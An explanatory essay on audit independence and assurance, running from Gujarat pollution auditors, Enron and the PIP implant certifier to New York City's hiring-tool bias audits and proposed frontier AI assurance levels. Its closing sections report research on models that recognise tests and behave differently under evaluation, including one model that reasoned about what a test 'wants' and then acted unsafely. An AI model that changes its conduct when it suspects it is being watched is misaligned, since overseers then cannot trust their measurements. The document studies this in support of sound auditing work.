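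In a hypothetical case, a vendor is worth $500,000 in future profit to its audit firm, and a critical report raises the chance of losing the vendor by 30 percentage points. The critical report then costs the firm $150,000 on average. If the penalty for a misleading report is $1 million, an honest report is more profitable only if the chance of getting caught is above 15%. A reformer can reduce the expected loss from a critical report, raise the chance of getting caught or raise the penalty.

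Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

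Even an assessor that takes no fees can depend on the frontier AI developer it assesses. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that assessors need developers' cooperation to examine future models, so they may avoid findings that would put this access at risk. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they are admitting a weakness in their own field.

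The usual defence of letting vendors pay their auditors depends on customers being able to tell a good audit from a bad one, and buyers of AI assurance often cannot. The defence is that auditors need a good reputation. If customers learn that an auditor passes everyone, they will stop trusting its reports, and vendors will stop paying for them.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised trial with the environmental regulator in 2009 and 2010. Since 1996, highly polluting plants had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent the results to the regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. An auditor could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for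 filing inaccurate reports.

An audit of a typical plant should have cost about 40,000 rupees (then about $800), but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random choice, 233 of them moved to a new system and 240 stayed with the old one. The new system had four parts:

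1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

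Many reports under the old system were false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but when engineers checked, 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

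The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

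Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants cleaned up because they had most to fear from the regulator. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but in over 70% when they found one at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them, which supports the critics' demand for consequences.

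The trial cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the plants received all the parts together. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and the parts probably depend on one another. If the regulator had only raised the fee, a dishonest auditor could have kept the extra money, and if it had only repeated the readings, plants could still have shopped for a lenient auditor.

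Weak evidence suggests that pay for accuracy mattered. When the bonuses began, reported pollution in the plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But the bonuses started at the same time for all of these plants, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

### What may not carry over to AI

A regulator could assign AI auditors and pay them from a pool without much new science, but repeating their measurements is harder. In Gujarat, engineers could sample the same chimney with the same methods a few days later and compare the two readings. Some AI audits can be repeated in a similar way. A second assessor could put the same ten thousand applications through a hiring tool and compare the selection rates, provided that the vendor had kept the version the first assessor tested.

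Two honest experts may disagree about whether a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate, and a third opinion would not prove which of them was right. If an assessor's pay depended on agreeing with a second expert, the assessor might write what that expert was likely to say.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could plant a known fault in a copy of the hiring tool and give that copy to several auditors. An auditor who misses the fault has failed a fair test, though one who finds it may still miss faults that nobody planted.

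The markets also differ in size. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working for these plants in the first year, while only six companies signed the White House accord, and few organisations can assess their models in depth. A new assessor might need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings like this, though these also give the assessor more time to grow close to the company.

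The auditors in Gujarat mostly misreported simple measurements, but an AI auditor can mislead readers by truthfully answering an easy question. Assigning auditors at random would not prevent this if the vendor still set the scope of the audit.

### Enron and the overseer of auditors

Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, was also its consultant. Enron paid $27 million for the consulting and $25 million for the audit, according to figures that Brundage and colleagues cite. The consulting meant Andersen could be auditing work it had helped to design.

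Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that an auditor could sell to a listed company it audited, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

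PCAOB inspectors review parts of an audit and record a serious deficiency if the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion. A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. About two decades after Enron, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 12% of the Big Four audits they inspected in 2020, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025). Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

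In 2025 the share of the Big Four's inspected audits with faults fell to 8%. Across all inspected firms it fell from 38% to 23%, according to Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026), but it was still 58% at foreign firms outside the global networks. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of inspected audits of American brokerage firms.

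CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions the improvement. It notes that EY's rate fell from 37% in the 2023 inspections to 5% in 2025, a drop far too large to be chance. Meanwhile, the SEC under the Trump administration had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the new board to drop findings, but concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process.

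Enforcement has also slowed. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the board's chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, says the PCAOB is still working out why inspection results improved.

A lower deficiency rate could result from better auditing or weaker inspection, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. The PCAOB has at least given the public a regular measure of audit quality, which AI auditing lacks. But the measure is only as reliable as the inspectors, whose independence depends on politicians much as auditors' independence depends on clients.

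### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. About 300,000 women received them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). EU law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to do this. The certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested.

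French authorities discovered the unapproved silicone in 2010, and PIP became insolvent. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, therefore sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the silicone was unapproved.

The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps needed to carry out its duties. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain that the court confirmed that a notified body's role is to protect the people who ultimately receive the devices. The ruling left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages.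 DW overstated the ruling when it reported that the court had cleared TÜV Rheinland of responsibility.

National courts reached different decisions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had had no reason to be suspicious. In another case in 2020, it accepted that patients could in principle claim damages from a notified body that neglected its duties. In 2021, an appeal court in Paris held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence.

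The EU now requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to medical device makers at least once every five years, but the AI Act does not require its periodic audits to be unannounced. An AI company could deceive an assessor by supplying a different version of the model from the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors have limited ability to verify when a developer has changed a model, even by accident.

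### Remedies for AI assessors

Most of the remedies that people propose for AI come from these older fields. They change different parts of the auditor's incentives:

| Remedy | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of payments and other ties | Readers can be wary of an assessor with a conflict of interest | The conflict remains, and readers must guess how much it matters |
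| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Staff have less reason to please a possible future employer | Specialists are scarce |
| Ban on consulting for audit clients | The assessor has less to lose and does not judge its own advice | The audit fee still comes from the client |
| Assigned assessors with pooled payment | A company cannot reward leniency with more work | Whoever assigns the work may do it badly |
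| Public assessors | The assessor needs no clients | Governments struggle to pay for expertise and may apply political pressure |
| An auditor of auditors | Bad work is more likely to come to light | It needs a way to recognise bad work |
| Liability | Bad work costs the assessor more | Assessors may refuse risky jobs or write vague reports |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest. Desai wants assessors to reveal commercial relationships before they start work and explain how they manage any conflicts. They should also disclose whether they used an AI auditor that shares a model with the system under assessment. Brundage and colleagues also want disclosure, along with cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

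Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit during the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) records a disagreement among people who responded to the American agency about how much such rules achieve. Some wanted to apply the Sarbanes-Oxley definition of independence to AI. Others warned that an auditor can meet every formal rule and still be influenced by whoever pays. Strict rules also reduce the supply of auditors. The Mozilla Foundation told the European Commission that many likely auditors of platforms had existing ties to the industry.

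Who chooses the assessor and who pays are separate problems, and a law can address one without the other. When Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) demands a report, the company pays for it but has little chance to pick a lenient assessor, because the ICO must approve the choice. Paying assessors from a pooled fund goes further, because the fee no longer comes directly from the company.

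Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of money, including insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, and recommend more research before anyone picks one. They find insurers promising because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. But insurers care about the losses they cover, and rejected applicants seldom learn enough to sue, so an insurer has little reason to pay for a thorough bias audit. The Gujarat trial offers more direct support for a fund run by a regulator, at least where someone can check the assessor's results.

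Public assessors, such as the evaluators that California's ASSURE Act would place inside developers, do not need clients. But governments may struggle to keep enough experts and then hand the work back to industry. The US aviation regulator, for example, relied on Boeing employees to represent the regulator's interests in certifying Boeing's aircraft. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of these employees reported "undue pressure" from management. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

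Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to audit the auditors. The government would approve its standards, and the body could take away an auditor's accreditation. If it only read the auditors' files, it would notice missing evidence but might not discover that an auditor had overlooked a dangerous fault. Planting faults for auditors to find would be a better test. Funding that politicians could not easily cut would reduce the body's risk of facing the PCAOB's present troubles.

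ForHumanity told NTIA that auditors should be liable for "false assurance of compliance". Liability raises the penalty for a misleading report, and it gives injured people someone to sue if the manufacturer is bankrupt, as PIP was. But it is less effective when the assessor is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff. An organisation of that size could not pay for a $1 billion catastrophe, and it might refuse the work for fear of a ruinous lawsuit.

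To balance this, Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", legal protections for good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established best practices. Protecting a researcher from a lawsuit by the developer doesn't affect the rights of people the system has harmed, but protecting an auditor from lawsuits by those people is more dangerous because the accepted practice may be poor. Such a safe harbor might have protected TÜV Rheinland in every court, since the law did not generally require it to inspect PIP's invoices.

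## Whether checking fixed criteria finds the harms: New York City's bias audits

An auditor who is independent and honest can still miss a harm that nobody asked about. People who design audits disagree about how to prevent this. Lam and colleagues want auditors to check fixed criteria, while others want them to ask more openly what could go wrong, as in the work CDEI called risk assurance.

With fixed criteria, employers know in advance what they have to do, readers can compare one tool with another, and regulators can prove a breach. A general duty to look for harms would be hard to enforce. But the people who write fixed criteria have to anticipate the harms. Britain's ICO found that some hiring tools guessed applicants' ethnicity from their names, which an auditor who only compared selection rates would not have discovered.

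New York City's Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023, sets fixed criteria for bias audits. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Under the department's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

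Two hospitals could therefore buy the same ranking tool and only one would need an audit, because the law does not apply to a hospital whose recruiters give the ranking and the interview equal weight.

DCWP held two public hearings before it finalized the rules (DCWP, 2023). In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) reviewed the last round of written comments and found that vendors had pushed for narrower definitions, while civil society groups had warned that employers would use the word "substantially" to declare themselves exempt.

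An employer with a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants that it uses the tool. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* lists what the notice should cover, including the qualities the tool assesses, the data it uses and how to request an alternative process. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer can refuse this request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree.

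These duties fall on the employer, even though the vendor usually controls the software and much of the data. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so it is unclear how large a fine could become.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the hiring tool selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.60, or 0.70.

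American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule: a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and may lead to an investigation. The hiring tool's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer could publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.33.

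### What the number leaves out

The impact ratio does not measure whether a tool picks good candidates. A tool that scored people at random would have a ratio close to 1, given enough applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. If the software inflated scores equally for every group, a bias audit would not reveal the fault.

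The audit also omits age and disability. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal case alleging that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. New York's audit would not have compared older applicants with younger ones.

Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The reason is statistical. If only five Native Hawaiians apply, one decision changes their selection rate by 20 percentage points. But the groups left out are often those with the least protection. In the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, this rule removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups.

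An employer can also publish an audit based largely on other employers' applicants, so a hospital's audit might mostly describe how the tool treats people who apply to banks. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. When real data is scarce, auditors may use test data instead, and in at least one case they used a random number generator to score imaginary applicants.

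Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose the tool selects 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.83, but 20 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, it would have selected 50 of 120 women, and the ratio would be 0.69. On this worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed their missing data could be below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the missing applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants.

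### The search for published audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to search the websites and job pages of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

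The students found no audit for the other 373 employers, but this does not show that those employers broke the law. Some may not use these tools, or may use them in ways the law does not cover. Some may have posted an audit that the students did not find, and others may have ignored the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

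Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools because of the law. Avoiding them may reduce algorithmic bias, but nobody knows whether the people who now read the applications are fairer.

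Some employers seem to have paid for audits and then withheld them. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or knew the field well, and several auditors said clients had declined to publish. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator sue the employer, which might cost it far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report containing ratios below 0.8, though they do not know why.

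### What the audits found

Only 2% to 4% of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, depending on which of the paper's figures is right. But 53% of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues had found by November 2024 contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

Both results can be true because each audit contains many ratios. If 3% of all ratios are below 0.8, an audit that reports 30 ratios has about a 60% chance of including at least one below 0.8, assuming the ratios are independent.

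All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Auditors who had compared only men with women would have missed them all. This supports the critics of fixed criteria, since finding the gaps depended on including race in the list. But it also shows that a simple calculation can find gaps if the list includes the right characteristics.

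Auditors did not all calculate impact ratios the same way. By definition, an impact ratio cannot be above 1, yet 54% of the audits included at least one that was, mostly because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that would give "stellar results". Another auditor described a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women.

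### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on DCWP's first two years of enforcing the law. Its staff made test complaints by calling the city's helpline. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline advised one caller to complain to the employer.

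DCWP checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies published the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

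The violations are only potential, but the comparison shows an advantage of fixed criteria. A second reviewer could apply the same rules to the same public documents and show that the first had missed things. A bigger gap in DCWP's check was that it could not catch an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing, because all 32 companies had published an audit.

DCWP answered that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because DCWP mostly waited for complaints and most of the test complaints never reached it. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. But it declined to study why people complain so rarely, or to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to look for breaches on its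 own, but the Comptroller found that it did.

### Changes in 2026

DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has more money, more staff and a new research division. Levine has taken an interest in algorithmic decisions, and the firm advises employers to list their automated hiring tools. The agency will have to divide its attention among those tools, pricing and subscriptions.

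The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audits.

Other states have not copied New York City's audit requirement. Connecticut based part of its law on the city's but will require only notices, starting in October 2027 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts there may still consider an employer's own bias testing if someone sues. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, while New York City only requires employers to report such effects.

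### Why the law achieved so little

Published audits can miss many harms because their criteria are narrow, but that doesn't explain why employers published so few of them. A broader audit would have cost more and given employers more unfavorable results to hide.

Employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them better explains the missing audits. Nearly all the employers that replied to Wright and colleagues said they were exempt, and an auditor told Groves and colleagues that the definition created "huge loopholes". The evidence is limited, because only 26 employers replied and some were presumably exempt.

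Weak enforcement made the loopholes safer to use, since nobody checked the employers' claims. The available studies cannot separate the effects of weak enforcement from those of the vague definition, because every employer in the city faced both. Levine could test which matters more by having DCWP investigate employers that have published nothing. If few new audits appear, the definition is probably the main obstacle. Even perfect enforcement of the law would not stop employers from using a tool with a ratio of 0.70, because the law sets no minimum.

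An open inquiry would have run into the same problem, because employers could have exempted themselves from that too. Wright and colleagues propose instead covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool.

Once the scope is settled, a fixed test could start a broader inquiry. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that some clients were "frugal" with their data but gave full access once the first results showed a problem. A law could require such follow-up whenever a ratio falls below 0.8. Auditors would then have a stronger motive to choose data that keeps the ratio just above 0.8, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. Someone would therefore have to repeat a sample of their calculations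 on data that the employer did not select.

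## How much confidence the evidence can support

Anyone with the same records as the auditor can recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio and be almost certain of the answer. Claims about what a complex AI system will do are much harder to support, and people disagree about whether auditors can yet give high assurance about them. The EU requires auditors of the largest online platforms to give reasonable assurance for every conclusion, including those about algorithms, so it assumes that they can. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors of frontier developers have so far given only the lowest of four levels of assurance.

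### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which an outsider verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep but secure access to non-public information. The proposal covers companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and focuses on those that do not release their models for others to copy. Its scope is wider than the catastrophic risks in the Illinois law and includes deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

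The audit covers the whole company because a true finding about one product can mislead. A developer might protect its public chatbot well while its staff use a more powerful model with fewer safeguards.

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tell readers how far to trust the findings. The costs and dates are rough guesses from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and cost | When feasible |
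|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company states | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Also some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
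| AAL-3, high | Also the full internals of every model, the training data, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Also the computer hardware, logs that reveal tampering, and sites the auditor can inspect without warning | Very little, though a completely new way of cheating could still succeed | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

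Suppose a developer says it tested a model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. At AAL-1, the auditor would run separate tests and read the developer's account of its own tests. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests and check internal records to see whether managers followed the release rule. At AAL-3, the auditor would watch the decision as it happened, and would probably notice if the developer had secretly trained another model. AAL-4 is meant to convince someone who expects the developer to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to trust each other's compliance with shared safety standards.

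"Frontier AI Auditing" describes AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the peak of current practice and counts METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits to reach it. The paper recommends AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It considers AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. METR has since worked with more internal material, so practice may have moved towards AAL-2.

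### Comparison with the accountants' levels

AAL-1 takes the name "limited assurance" from accountancy, and its conclusions are worded similarly, for example that the auditor found no evidence of a particular danger in three weeks of testing. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call such a short engagement an audit. They do not match "reasonable assurance" to any one level, but the EU's definition of it in its rules for platform audits is closest to AAL-3, or "high assurance".

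An accountant's assurance level describes the risk of a wrong conclusion about a particular piece of information, while an AAL also reflects how much of the company the auditor examined and how far the auditor relied on the company's honesty. An auditor could therefore have reasonable assurance that ChatGPT offers a legally required setting, even if nobody could give AAL-3 assurance about OpenAI. The disagreement is sharper over broad conclusions, such as whether OpenAI has adequately reduced ChatGPT's systemic risks.

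On both scales, confidence is separate from the result, so an auditor can be highly confident that safeguards are poor. Kim and colleagues combine confidence and result in a single set of four ratings. The lowest means that the assessor lacked enough access, and the next means that the system falls short of basic industry expectations. If the assessor lacks access at one stage of the system's life, the whole system gets the lowest rating. This gives organisations a reason to grant access, but the lowest rating is not evidence of a bad system.

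### Access to models and staff

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and may let the evaluator train the model further. White-box access gives full access to the internals.

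An evaluator who can only use the finished product may learn little about the underlying model, because safety filters can hide the model's capabilities. Limits on the number of queries also make rare behavior easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 uses, an evaluator who sends 500 queries has a 61% chance of never seeing it. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator would need about 3,000 queries.

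Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. They suggest letting auditors work on company premises or in secure computing environments, where the developer cannot watch the tests and the auditor cannot take away the developer's secrets. AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined piloted such an environment, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

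Interviews with staff may also become less informative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) worry that the people responsible for this work may not understand it. They propose that independent auditors work inside the developer and question staff about selected pieces of research, without AI help, much as examiners question a doctoral student. If nobody on the team could explain the work, the team would have to stop developing it until somebody could. AEF-1, the existing voluntary standard for outside evaluators, does not require access to the people who built the system.

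### Tests that measure something else

Giving auditors more access does not help if the test is poor. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Without these, a reader might think a model had improved because it gave three harmful answers in 100 instead of six, when chance could easily explain the difference.

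Many safety benchmarks barely resemble real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed about 210 and found that 68% judged models on single exchanges. A model that refuses one blunt request for help with a cyberattack might still help with it through a series of smaller requests. Only 38% of the benchmarks based their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

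*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that none of the 194,955 public benchmark questions it analyzed covered abilities such as evading human oversight or self-replication. Developers and evaluators have private tests that examine these abilities to some extent. But an auditor who relied only on public benchmarks would have no evidence about some of the risks that worry people most.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a better "safety" score may only mean that the model is more capable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and to write down their criteria for success before seeing any results. Developers would have to promise not to train on the auditor's questions. These rules would make cheating harder, but someone would still have to show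 that the test predicts behaviour in real use.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. In each commercial family, the latest model tested did best, and newer commercial models have come out since, so today's may well score higher.

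Recognising a test when asked is different from changing behaviour because of it. In *SayDo* (2026), an experiment with models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If the model always suspected a test in the laboratory and never in a factory, an auditor in the laboratory would measure 24% when the rate in the factory was 39%.

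The models' suspicion that they were being tested may not have caused the difference. A model may be more likely to suspect a test when the danger is obvious, and obvious dangers are easier to avoid. In one run, a model reasoned that the task was probably a test in which it should refuse, then concluded that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on results.

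Auditors cannot rely on a model's stated reasoning to show whether it suspects a test. Developers' reports usually count only the cases where that reasoning mentions a test, but according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), what a model has learned about tests may change its behaviour without any such mention. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that models can be aware of tests in different ways, so a single awareness score can mislead.

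Li and colleagues recommend publishing, with each safety result, how easily models can tell that they are being tested. This would warn readers when the evidence is weak, but it would not show how the model behaves in real use. Researchers can also alter the internal signals linked to recognising a test and see whether the model behaves differently. An outside auditor would need white-box access to do this.

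### Sound parts in a faulty system

Suppose the software that reads job applications leaves foreign nursing qualifications blank, and the ranking model gives low scores to nurses with no qualification. Each part might pass its own tests, but together they would reject qualified nurses.

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for AI audits similar to those aerospace companies have long used to check how components work together. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that examined the links between a system's components, between a system and its surroundings, or between several AI systems. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed or described an approach without applying an existing one. Most lacked an external auditor, nearly 75% used internal auditing, and fewer than 5% cited an established standard. They concluded that these "audits" are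 closer to evaluations than to formal audits. Their search ended in November 2024, so it missed newer work.

Access has been identified as a major constraint on auditing. When a vendor builds a hiring tool on another company's model, the vendor and its auditor may both be unable to examine that model. Only about a quarter of the documents discussed the involvement of outside suppliers.

### Findings that go out of date

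A supplier may also change its model after the audit. Davis and colleagues cite research showing that such changes affect the systems other companies built on the model. Even if the model stays the same, a developer can alter the system's behaviour by giving it a new tool, loosening a safety filter or rewriting its standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues found that most assessments in 2025 were one-off, and that companies often updated their systems without giving assessors a chance to reassess them.

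Their remedy is for each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or be downgraded when those conditions change. A certificate for the hiring tool might name both the tool's version and the model it runs on. Auditors would review slow-changing things, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. They would look again after a new release or a serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for behaviour that can change overnight.

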